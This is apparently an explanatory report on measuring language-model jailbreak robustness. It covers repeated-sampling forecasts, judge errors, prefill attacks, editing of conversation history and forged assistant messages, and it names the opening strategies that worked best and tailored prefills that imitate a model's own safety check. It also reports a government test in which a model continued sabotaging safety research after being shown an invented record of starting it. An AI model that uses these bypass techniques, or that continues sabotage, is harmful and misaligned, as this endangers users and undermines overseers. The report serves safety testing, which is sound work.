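| 10 | 61% | 41% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89.4% | 9.1% |

The simplified formula gives 73.2% at 100 attempts, which is close enough, but it gives −69% at one attempt. For small N, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 9.0% at one attempt.

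In this example, a request that has survived 100 attempts has an average failure rate of 0.38%, and about 60% of such requests will break before attempt 1,000. A common way of forecasting ignores this. It treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate, so a request with no failures in 100 samples counts as unbreakable. SABER instead finds the values of α and β that best explain the failure counts across all requests, including the zeros. In its most accurate version, the forecast starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and takes only α from the fit:

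ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

With 73.6% at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the formula predicts 89.5% at 1,000. In the formula, a small α means slow growth after the early attempts, because many requests are very hard to break. The paper states the opposite when it discusses how many attempts an attacker needs, but its equations don't support that.

To test the method, the team ran three attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B and scored the answers with two judges. They drew 10,000 samples for each of the 159 HarmBench requests to check the forecasts against measured success rates. With only 100 samples per request, SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the common method. Its largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. The forecasts were more often too low than too high, so a tester who uses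 one to approve a product should leave some margin.

The forecasts also show why single-attempt rankings are unreliable. One of the attacks, ADV-LLM, appends text written by a specially trained model to the request. Another makes the same random changes as Best-of-N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions imply that ADV-LLM breaks about 27% of requests on the first attempt and random changes about 15%. Random changes overtake ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they lead by 93% to 75%. The fit for ADV-LLM has both α and β below one, so its success rates on individual requests cluster near 0% and 100%. Random changes have a modest chance of success on many more requests, so extra attempts help them more. Similarly, when a developer compares two versions of a model, the one that looks safer on a single attempt could be less safe for a user with a regenerate button.

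SABER is less suited to a very safe product. In all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the attack broke more than 70% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, so there were plenty of failures to fit. If a developer is aiming for 1%, nearly every request will have no failures in 100 samples, and the estimate of α will depend on a handful of exceptions. The Beta distribution also failed a statistical check in 3 of the 12 cases. Some requests may also be unbreakable, for instance because a filter always catches them. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, in which the attack success rate levels off below 100%, but 100 samples are too few to tell a request that can never be broken from one that breaks once in a million attempts.

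The fitted values don't carry over to the regenerate feature either, because the attacks used a new prompt for each attempt. To forecast the effect of regenerating, testers would have to sample 100 answers to each unchanged request and fit the curve again.

How testers divide their samples also matters. In a simulation with 10,000 samples in total, the best estimate of α came from taking about ten samples for each of 1,000 requests. Proving that one dangerous request meets its target instead takes hundreds of thousands of samples of the same conversation. A tester therefore needs to sample many requests a few times each to find the weak ones, then sample those that would do the most harm many more times.

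### Estimating the rate for the riskiest wording

A developer worried about a model giving out one recipe needs the robustness target to hold for the riskiest of the thousands of ways to ask for it, so a forecast for the average request isn't much help. Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate the failure rate of the riskiest wording from a small test.

The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training to write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they estimated the probability that a Claude model would give harmful content. In most experiments, they used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a key word in it given the words before. This takes much less computation than drawing samples, but the key-word probability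 applies to an attacker who can prefill the words before it.

The forecast uses only the ten questions with the highest probabilities in a small test. The team converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots it against the logarithm of how rare such a question is. For the riskiest questions, the points tend to lie near a straight line, which the team extends to larger numbers of questions. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore multiplies −log p for the riskiest one by about the same factor.

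For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a rate of 1 in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75. The line predicts a rate of about 1 in 180 for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and 1 in 49 for the riskiest of 100,000. Someone who found the riskiest of the 100,000 and regenerated the answer 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one failure, even though no question in the original test had a failure rate above 1 in 1,000.

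Jones and colleagues made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their estimate of the highest failure rate was within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the questions. This is a considerable advantage in a safety test, where a low estimate can lead to an unsafe product being approved.

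They also ran a smaller test that is closer to the regenerate feature. They sent 10,000 questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku and drew 100 answers to each, or 500 when failures were especially rare. They then counted the answers that contained a key word for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest failure rate would exceed one half. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by 17 percentage points on average.

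If the estimated rate is off by a factor of ten, the safe number of attempts is too. The method is therefore better for warning a developer that a larger test will probably find failures than for proving that a product meets its target. It relies on only ten questions, so a few unusual ones can shift the line a long way. The questions in both sets also came from the same generator, so the results don't cover an attacker who learns from refusals and writes different kinds of questions.

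### Results for 2026 models

More recent models resist simple attacks better. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, which an attacker model rewrote. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added Fable 5.1.

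| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: write several prompts, keep the most promising, rewrite them | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting in response to refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The repeated-rewriting figures come from incomplete runs, and Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of Fable 5.1's higher rates. Developers still have good reason to repeat their tests for every release, because the newest of the three models did worst overall on the two attacks that all three faced.

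These percentages are hard to use in the formula because an "attempt" means different things in different rows. One attempt at tree search can involve many prompts and replies. For the fixed disguises, Franco tried six on each request and counted each as a separate attempt. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were 0.17% of attempts, but they could involve as many as 1% of the requests. The 0.17% figure could therefore understate the chance that an attacker with all six disguises succeeds by a factor of six.

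In the tree search, about half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first of up to three rounds. Franco concludes that further rounds bring diminishing returns and that the models' deeper refusal behaviour is stable. But the same pattern would appear if requests differed in difficulty, because the easy ones would succeed first and the hard ones would remain. In the Beta example, the success rate among requests that have not yet succeeded falls from 9.1% on the first attempt to 0.38% after 100, yet most of the requests that remain after 100 attempts still succeed by attempt 1,000. Three rounds are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

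Empty replies also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Repeated redraws would shrink Fable 5's advantage if they sometimes turned an empty reply into an answer, but not if the same request always got an empty reply. A tester could settle this by resending each request that got an empty reply another hundred times.

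The study didn't redraw unchanged requests, so it doesn't give a value of p for the regenerate button. FAR.AI's baseline stopped at ten plain draws per request. A developer with a regenerate target for a 2026 model will have to measure the rate on its own product.

### When the judge's errors add up

A judge's random errors accumulate over repeated attempts just as the model's failures do. Even if the judge wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000, 63% of the requests that never produced a harmful answer will be counted as failures after 1,000 samples each. To keep that share below 5%, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need nearly 60,000 harmless answers, all judged correctly, to show that the rate is that low.

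False positives also distort forecasts. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a request with a true failure rate of one in a million appears to fail about once in 1,000 samples. This hides the hardest requests, which are the ones that keep the curve from reaching 100%. A method such as SABER would fit the judge's errors along with the model's failures and predict that the model will eventually fail on nearly every request.

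A judge's errors are rarely purely random, and repeated sampling tends to find the answers that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues compared their judges on the 100 draws per request from Llama 2. The simplest judge, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, scored 100% of the requests as broken. A trained classifier scored 80% as broken, and the judge model with the scoring guide scored 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. In another experiment, which translated requests into less common languages, the phrase list gave a 96% success rate and the judge model 2.7%. The team read the final answers from one of the tested models and found that 31 out of 50 had merely translated the request back into English.

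People can remove false positives by reading every flagged answer, as Hughes and colleagues did, but sampling has to continue if they reject one. Hughes and colleagues' program stopped working on a request after detecting a success. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken without having had its full 10,000 attempts. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N, making those models appear to have reached a limit. A tester can avoid the problem by drawing all N samples whatever the judge flags, or by resuming whenever a reviewer rejects an answer.

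A panel of judges is cheaper than human readers, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. In Franco's study, the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion for Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one judge's vote was enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. The share of flagged successes that the panel upheld ranged from 15.5% in one set of attacks to 93.8% in another. The panel reviewed only answers that an earlier scorer had flagged, so it couldn't catch failures that scorer had missed.

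When a judge misses failures, the model looks safer than it is, but the effect is smaller if the misses are random. If a judge randomly misses one real failure in four, 1,000 attempts are about as likely to produce a detected failure as 750 attempts scored by a perfect judge, because each further failure gives the judge another chance to catch one. But if it always misses a certain kind of answer, such as one that opens with a refusal and then supplies the content, extra samples won't help it detect that kind. Franco found answers like this in about a fifth of a small sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, so anyone checking a judge has to read whole answers, not just the opening lines.

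Testers can measure the effect of false positives by running the judge on many model answers that people have read and found harmless, then plotting ASR@N as they would in a real test. Since none of those answers is a failure, any rise in the curve comes from the judge's false positives.

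## Testing what happens when the user writes the start of the answer

In most of the tests so far, the model chose its own first words. A refusal is most likely to begin there, so a user who can write those words gets past that point. Any product that allows prefill therefore needs its own measurement of p, which can be thousands of times higher with prefill than without it for the same request.

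### Why the first words matter

Suppose someone asks a model for a forbidden recipe. Because of its safety training, the model almost always begins with a refusal, and the chance that its first token is agreeable is, say, 1 in 10,000. After that token, the rest of an agreeable opening is likely, so each of the next nine tokens might have an 80% chance. The chance that the model writes the whole ten-token opening is then about 1 in 75,000. If it goes on to supply the recipe half the time, such openings add about 1 in 150,000 to the failure rate.

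A user who prefills just the first word removes the 1 in 10,000 and leaves everything else as it was. The failure rate rises to about 1 in 15. If the user prefills all ten tokens, it rises to 1 in 2. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine write this out formally in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). Normally the model draws its first token from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. A prefill fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the first token that the model draws for itself comes from

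P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Once a reply has agreed to help, a refusal becomes much less likely.

In 2023, Vega and colleagues showed that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this happened because the safety training of the time acted mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model trained that way learns to start with a refusal but learns much less about stopping once a harmful answer is under way. Researchers have since trained models to recover from such openings, so the finding describes the models of 2024, and a tester has to measure how far it applies to a newer one.

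Two models can have the same failure rate without prefill for quite different reasons.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model opens with agreement | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance of the forbidden answer after that opening | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failure rate without prefill | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| User's chance of success in ten prefilled tries | 99.9% | 0.5% |

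A tester who draws 300,000 ordinary samples from each model will see about three failures from each and wrongly conclude that they are equally safe. Model A is safe only when it writes its own opening, whereas Model B often starts badly but nearly always stops. In a product that allows prefill, Model B's failure rate would still be 50 times the target of 1 in 100,000.

If a developer makes a model a thousand times less likely to begin its answer by agreeing, and changes nothing else, the failure rate falls a thousandfold when the model writes its own opening but stays the same when the user prefills an agreeable one.

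Ordinary samples can provide some evidence that a model can recover from a bad opening. Model B agrees and then backs out in about one reply in 50, so a tester who reads 150 replies has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If thousands of replies include no such case, they provide no evidence about whether the model can recover.

### What prefill adds to an equal number of tries

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI published the largest measurement of this effect in February 2026. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. Such models have to rely on their own training because users can switch off any filters. The requests came from ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

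The team defined 23 strategies for writing an opening and produced five different openings per strategy for every request, so each model received 115 openings per request, or 20,585 in all. For 20 of the strategies, the team used a public copy of Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed to write the openings, which a real attacker could also download. For the other three, short programs distorted existing openings, for example by reversing the text.

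One judge model rated how much each answer would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and another labelled the answer harmful or harmless. An answer counted as a success only if the first judge rated it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful.

Struppek and colleagues reported two success rates. The best-strategy rate is an ASR@5 for an attacker who already knows which strategy works best on the model. To calculate it, they counted how many requests each strategy broke with at least one of its five versions, and took the highest figure. The any-strategy rate is an ASR@115 for an attacker who tries every version of every strategy.

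They also sent every request 115 times without a prefill, a comparison that Microsoft's test of invented assistant messages lacked. To match the best-strategy rate, they split the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five and took the best group. This is a useful control because the best of 23 results looks good even when the results differ only by chance.

The team looked most closely at six large recent models. Without prefill, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most reliably, while DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests at least once in 115 tries. With prefill, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. When all 115 openings were tried, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model, and the lowest was 75%, for the Thinking version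 of Qwen3-Next.

If five tries break 90% of requests, at least 18% of the individual answers were failures, because each broken request includes at least one failed answer out of five. That is at least 18,000 times the rate allowed by a target of 1 in 100,000. On DeepSeek-R1, five well-chosen prefills broke more requests than 115 plain redraws, so an attacker who could prefill needed far fewer attempts.

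In most model families, prefill attacks succeeded at similar rates at every size, and in one, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, they succeeded more often against the larger models. The team concluded that susceptibility probably depends more on training data and safety training than on the number of parameters. A developer who tests a small model therefore can't assume that a larger one will do better.

The choice of opening mattered far more. These are average success rates across the six models:

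| Kind of opening | Requests broken within five tries |
|---|---|
| Imitation of internal system messages or policies | 73.7% |
| Invented scholarly references on the topic | 67.5% |
| Text signalling that a set of instructions is already under way | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Generic agreement | 19.6% |

Openings that broke up the text with reversed words or stray punctuation generally worked poorly. A tester who tried only generic agreement, the most obvious choice, would have found about a quarter of what the most effective strategy found. Some strategies worked only on particular models. Switching languages, for instance, worked on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

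These percentages apply to the open models of early 2026. Each is based on 179 requests, so it is uncertain by about five points either way. The team ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking in compressed form to save memory. Compression may change how often a model refuses, so a company that hosts one of these models should test the exact version it serves.

### Where the text goes in a reasoning model

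Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, with markers that separate the two parts. A user may be able to prefill the start of either part.

Struppek and colleagues mainly put their openings at the start of the reasoning. When the attack worked on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful content usually appeared within the reasoning, often as step-by-step instructions, and the model then refused in its final answer. The team counted these cases as successes. That is appropriate for an open-weight model, because the user can read everything it writes. In a product that hides the reasoning, the same sample might do no harm, and counting it would overstate p for that product.

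They also tried skipping the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it and then prefilling the answer. This often worked too, though the answers tended to be less detailed. The newer Qwen models mostly ignored the marker and reasoned anyway.

The position of the prefill can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model family from OpenAI. When the team prefilled the reasoning of the 120-billion-parameter version, all 115 openings together succeeded on only 25% of requests, so testing only the reasoning would have made the model look fairly robust. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the openings succeeded on at least 99%.

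The team then wrote openings for individual models. They read GPT-OSS's replies to borderline requests outside the test set and noticed that it usually began with a short safety check. An opening that imitated this check but ended by approving the request succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the reasoning left in place. They say this took little effort. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general strategy had succeeded on 32% of requests. A similar opening raised that to 55%, and to 84% when they also cut the reasoning short.

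A model may therefore do well against a standard list of prefills only because nobody has yet written a prefill specifically for it. Qwen3-Next Thinking looked like the most robust of the six models until the team tried prefills tailored to it.

### Whether the answers are any good

A prefill that makes a model comply could also make it less competent, which would matter to a user who needs a correct answer. Struppek and colleagues tested this by prefilling answers to harmless mathematics and science questions. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When its reasoning was left empty, its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all the strategies. The tailored opening let it reason, and its accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next's accuracy fell little or not at all under most strategies.

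So the loss comes mainly from skipping the reasoning. That helps the provider if the forbidden task involves calculation or planning, but much less if the user wants facts the model already knows. Most requests in the study were factual, such as general questions about causing casualties. The team didn't test specialised technical problems or check whether the harmful answers were correct. They expect that most were, since the same models are usually accurate on ordinary questions. The mathematics results make this less certain for GPT-OSS when its reasoning is left empty.

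The team also compared prefilled answers with answers from uncensored copies of the same models, made by editing their parameters. Given five tries without prefill, these copies answered between 78% and 98% of the requests. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers on clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answer better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the uncensored copy's answer better in 86% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The GPT-OSS result may overstate the advantage of prefill, because the team compared the highest-scoring answer from each side and had up to 115 prefilled answers to choose from, but only five from the uncensored copy.

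Making an open-weight model robust to prefill has limited benefit, because users could still turn to an uncensored copy even if the developer fixed the weakness completely. Users have no such alternative when only the provider runs the model, so fixing the weakness is worth more in that case.

### Prefill scores in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports on prefill in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model's abilities and safety tests. Its measure, full-turn prefill susceptibility, differs from the attack in the FAR.AI study. The tester inserts complete harmful messages as if the model had written them, then checks how the model behaves in its next message. Anthropic considers ordinary prefill, which uses an unfinished message, more powerful, but its newer models generally no longer accept it from outside users.

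The scores come from an automated audit in which an investigator model talks with the model under test. The investigator can write the tested model's messages, and it can rewind the conversation and try again. A judge model then scores each investigation on several dozen measures. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations from some 1,450 scenarios. The prefill score covers only the investigations in which the investigator used prefill. Lower scores are better, and 10 is the worst.

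Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Fable 5 has the same core model with additional safeguards, so it probably has the same underlying weakness, although Anthropic did most of its testing on Mythos 5. Anthropic also reports in Claude Sonnet 5's system card that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks than Sonnet 4.6, even though Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse.

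The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 before its release by giving it the role of an AI research agent. The model never sabotaged safety research when it started the work itself. When the institute gave it an invented record in which it had already begun the sabotage, it actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The test measured misbehaviour by an agent rather than forbidden answers, but it shows that a model with no failures in ordinary testing can fail when someone else writes the beginning. The institute warned that a model may never meet such a record in real use, and that all the models could recognise its tests as tests when asked.

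For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic enlarged the audit to about 4,100 investigations and again included the prefill measure. The audit found less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5, but its key findings don't mention prefill. Overall improvement is poor evidence of improvement on prefill, as Sonnet 5 shows. In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with more permissive safeguards. A buyer should look for the prefill score of the exact version on offer.

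Even then, a score on a ten-point scale can't be used in the formula for N attempts. The score can be used to rank models, but anyone who has a target to meet still has to count failures among samples.

### Choosing the prefills

A test should begin with the product, because p depends on where the product accepts text. That might be an unfinished assistant message in an API request, a field in a playground, or a command that continues an edited answer. To check whether a route works as prefill, the tester can write half a harmless sentence, such as one about the weather, and see whether the model completes it. If the model starts a new reply instead, the product has treated the text as an earlier message, and the route belongs in a test of history editing.

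The FAR.AI results suggest what to try at each place where prefill works:

- Agreement that names the request, with generic agreement for comparison.
- The three strategies that did best, with openings written afresh for each request.
- Openings in languages other than that of the request.
- Openings modelled on the way this model begins its replies to borderline requests. These matter most for a model that resists everything else.
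- Partial answers that the model wrote itself, taken from rare ordinary samples in which it started to comply.
- The openings that honest customers use, such as a bracket that starts JSON or a character's first line in a role-play.

The test should include the model's own partial answers because models seem to follow their own text more readily. When Anthropic had models continue old coding sessions, it found that they were more likely to do something destructive if the session was originally theirs. Anthropic averaged over sessions from several models to make the comparison fair, but a test of how well a model resists attackers should report the highest figure instead. Natural openings also help prevent a misleadingly good score, since some models can notice that they didn't write an opening.

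The ordinary customer openings show whether a common format raises the failure rate for people who mean no harm. The tester should also try these openings with harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything after a prefill would pass the safety test but be useless to customers.

A thorough test also has to let the user prefill more than once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of stopping itself after each sentence, and a complete answer takes 20 sentences. A single prefill then has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the whole answer. But if the product lets the user delete the refusal and continue from the last useful sentence, each sentence takes two tries on average, so the whole answer takes about 40 short tries. Struppek and colleagues left repeated prefills for future work, so their success rates may understate what a persistent user could do. For a product with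 both an edit and a continue command, the tester should count the whole series of tries as one campaign and measure how often campaigns succeed.

### Scoring only what the model wrote

The judge should see the request and the model's continuation, but not the prefill. Otherwise it may attribute the attacker's words to the model. A judge that looks for refusal phrases at the start of an answer would be especially unreliable, because the attacker wrote the start. Neither judge in the FAR.AI study received the prefills.

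Removing the prefill can also lead a judge to underrate a continuation that begins in the middle of a sentence or in scrambled text. Struppek and colleagues cleaned up garbled outputs automatically before scoring them. A tester can also have people read a sample of low-scoring continuations with the prefill restored to check whether the judge missed any real help.

A continuation can also repeat information from the prefill, which is a risk when an uncensored model writes long, detailed openings. The attacker gains nothing if the model only restates the opening, so for serious harms a reviewer should check what the continuation adds. This is easier when the opening is short.

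The judge should read everything the user can read, and nothing else. If the product displays the model's reasoning, harmful content there is a failure even when the model refuses in its final answer. The tester should also let answers run to the product's maximum length. The FAR.AI team capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and many of GPT-OSS's most detailed answers hit that limit.

### Applying the target to the worst prefill

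The target p ≤ q/N has to hold for the opening with the highest failure rate among those the product permits, because an attacker doesn't choose openings at random. If one of 115 openings works half the time and the others never work, the average failure rate is only 0.4%, but an attacker who knows which one works will need about two tries.

The search can start small because prefilled requests often fail at a high rate. If an opening works 18% of the time, 25 samples have a 99% chance of revealing it. A tester with 20 forbidden requests could try 115 openings on each and draw ten answers per opening, for a total of 23,000 samples. Another 23,000 samples without prefill would provide a baseline. If the target is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a single confirmed failure in a screen of this size is enough to expect that the product will miss the target, and the developer can fix the weakness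 before running a larger test.

The rate from the screen is a poor estimate for the opening that did worst. If all 115 openings had a true failure rate of 5%, there would still be about a three in four chance that at least one failed three or more times out of ten. The tester should measure the few worst openings again with new samples.

If nothing fails, the tester can draw 300,000 samples for each of the most dangerous combinations of request and opening. Clean results would support the target for those combinations, but not for openings that nobody tried. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 one-token prefills, which a program could work through, and 10 billion two-token prefills. If a product accepts a whole paragraph, the number of possible prefills has no practical limit. The method that Jones and colleagues used to forecast the riskiest of many questions might also forecast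 the riskiest of many openings, but testers should check that it does before anyone approves a product on that basis.

A provider can make the proof much easier by limiting which prefills the product accepts. If customers need prefill only to start a JSON object or choose one of four answer formats, the provider can offer those five openings as settings and reject everything else. The worst permitted prefill must then be one of the five, and a tester can draw 300,000 samples for each.

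## Testing what happens when earlier turns are rewritten

A prefill sets the start of the model's next reply, while history editing changes the turns before it. The risk from history editing depends on whose messages the user can edit. Users who can edit only their own messages can go back to before a refusal and try again, and the model won't see that it refused. Users who can edit the model's messages can also make it look as if the model had already agreed to help.

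### Returning to the point before a refusal

A user who can't get a forbidden answer by asking for it directly may start with a general question and make each request a little more specific. Suppose this takes four requests, the model accepts each one 20% of the time, and a refusal ends the conversation. The chance that the model accepts all four is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625.

A user who has to start over after every refusal loses all their progress. If each message works one time in five, getting through the first step takes five messages on average. Getting through two steps takes (5 + 1) × 5 = 30, because each attempt at the second step takes five messages to complete the first step and one more to try the second, and only one attempt in five works. By the same reasoning, three steps take (30 + 1) × 5 = 155 messages and four take (155 + 1) × 5 = 780.

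A user who can return to the last accepted step keeps their progress. Each step takes five messages on average, so all four steps take an average of 20.

| Messages sent | Chance of finishing if every refusal means starting afresh | Chance of finishing if the user returns to the last accepted step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 59% |
| 40 | 4.7% | 97% |
| 100 | 12% | almost 100% |

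The gap widens as the model gets stricter. If it accepted each step only 1% of the time, starting over would take an average of about 101 million messages, and returning to the last accepted step would take an average of 400.

A test that runs each conversation once from start to finish would miss this. If one in 625 four-step conversations succeeds, a tester who ran 100 of them would have an 85% chance of seeing no successes, even though a user with an edit button would need only about 20 messages to succeed.

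Regenerating a refused reply removes the refusal from the conversation, just as editing does, but editing also lets the user change the wording. Restricting edits to the user's latest message gives little protection, because that is the message the user wants to change right after a refusal.

The calculation assumes that the chance of acceptance is always 20%, whatever the earlier replies said and however often the user has tried. Real conversations probably have dead ends. For example, the model might accept step two with a reply so full of warnings that step three never works, and the user would waste messages until they went back further. In the extreme case, one first reply in 625 would lead to the answer and the others would lead nowhere, so returning to later steps would save almost no messages.

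The saving also shrinks if the user can send another message after a refusal, as most products allow. If the refusal has no effect on the next reply, continuing after it also takes 20 messages, so deleting it saves nothing. But if leaving it in place lowers the chance of acceptance from 20% to 2%, each remaining step takes 50 messages instead of five.

### How a refusal affects later answers

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested how a refusal affected later requests in the same conversation on ChatGPT's website in November 2025, when it ran GPT-5.1. In 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a copyrighted photo, asked the model to remove its watermark and was refused. ChatGPT then refused 116 of 120 requests for harmless pictures, such as a coffee cup on a table. In ten fresh conversations, it refused none of 40 such requests. It still wrote code when asked after a refusal, so the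 effect was confined to images. Only starting a new conversation reliably cleared the effect.

DeVilling didn't try editing the conversation back to before the photo. That would have shown whether the refusals came from the text of the conversation or from a record the product kept separately. If there is such a record, deleting the refusal may not help an attacker or an honest user who only wants a picture of a coffee cup.

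Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that the effect can go in either direction. Jordan gave nine models 60 questions, each seeking a negative opinion about a type of real institution, and asked each one ten times under each condition. In one condition the question came first. In another, the model had just refused an extreme version of the same question, and in a third it had just refused an extreme question about something else.

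After an unrelated refusal, five of the nine models complied significantly less often, by 12 to 31 percentage points, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 complied more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the milder version of a question 24.7% of the time when asked directly, but only 1.7% of the time after refusing the extreme version. Opus 5's rate rose from 29.3% to 65.8%. Deleting the refusal would therefore make Gemini much more likely to answer and Opus 5 less likely.

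These were requests for opinions, but robustness targets mostly concern requests for usable content, such as instructions or code. Jordan also tested six models on public test-set prompts that each model sometimes refused. Most of these prompts asked for usable content. No model became significantly more compliant after a refusal, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. Deleting refusals therefore probably helps an attacker more often than it hurts. However, Jordan left clearly harmful requests out of this part of the study, so a developer still has to measure the effect on the requests its target covers.

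### Inventing the model's side of the conversation

A user who can write the model's messages doesn't have to wait for it to accept each step. Microsoft's study of the Context Compliance Attack, published in March 2025, showed how little effort this takes. Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem added an invented assistant message in which the model offered to help, then had the user accept the offer. They tried this with 11 tasks, ranging from a rant full of swearing to recipes for drugs, poisons and bombs, on 18 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Phi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi families.

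Every model except the two versions of Llama 2 failed on several tasks, usually on the first of up to five tries. OpenAI's o1 was among the more resistant but still failed on six of the 11 tasks. The researchers also noticed that after a model gave restricted information on one subject, it often became more willing to discuss related ones.

Copilot and ChatGPT were unaffected because their servers kept their own copy of the conversation, but that protection depends on who else can write to that copy. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) found that apps connected to ChatGPT could add text to the stored conversation.

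A business can also unintentionally let visitors to its website rewrite earlier turns. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the conversation history with each message and did not check whether anyone had changed it. Visitors could therefore forge the chatbot's earlier replies without an API account. With seven of the eight plugins, they could also add system messages, which normally carry the website owner's instructions. The maker of the most popular plugin fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

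Kaya and colleagues also measured how much it matters whether a message is labeled as the user's or the assistant's. They gave 11 models the job of selling water bottles and tried to make them write code instead. When the owner's instructions told the models to stick to their role, an override in the user's message never worked, but one in an invented assistant message worked 38% of the time. In another test, they tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link through a notification tool. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in all ten trials when the override came from the user and complied in all ten when it came from an invented assistant message. These attacks targeted a shop's rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would give out a weapon recipe.

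These models are now old, and later tests had more mixed results. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three more recent models would accept a false claim about a well-known fact. After four truthful exchanges, the researchers either replaced the model's last reply with the false claim or presented the claim in the next message as a search result. The table shows the share of later replies in which the model accepted the claim.

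| Model | Claim placed in the model's earlier reply | Claim presented as a search result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.1% | 68.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.5% | 15.8% |

So these models didn't accept text just because it was labeled as their own. But a model can check basic arithmetic against what it learned in training, which it can't do for a claim that it agreed to help ten minutes ago. The study included no harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the Context Compliance Attack has stopped working. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that an invented record showed it had begun, which is a reason for caution.

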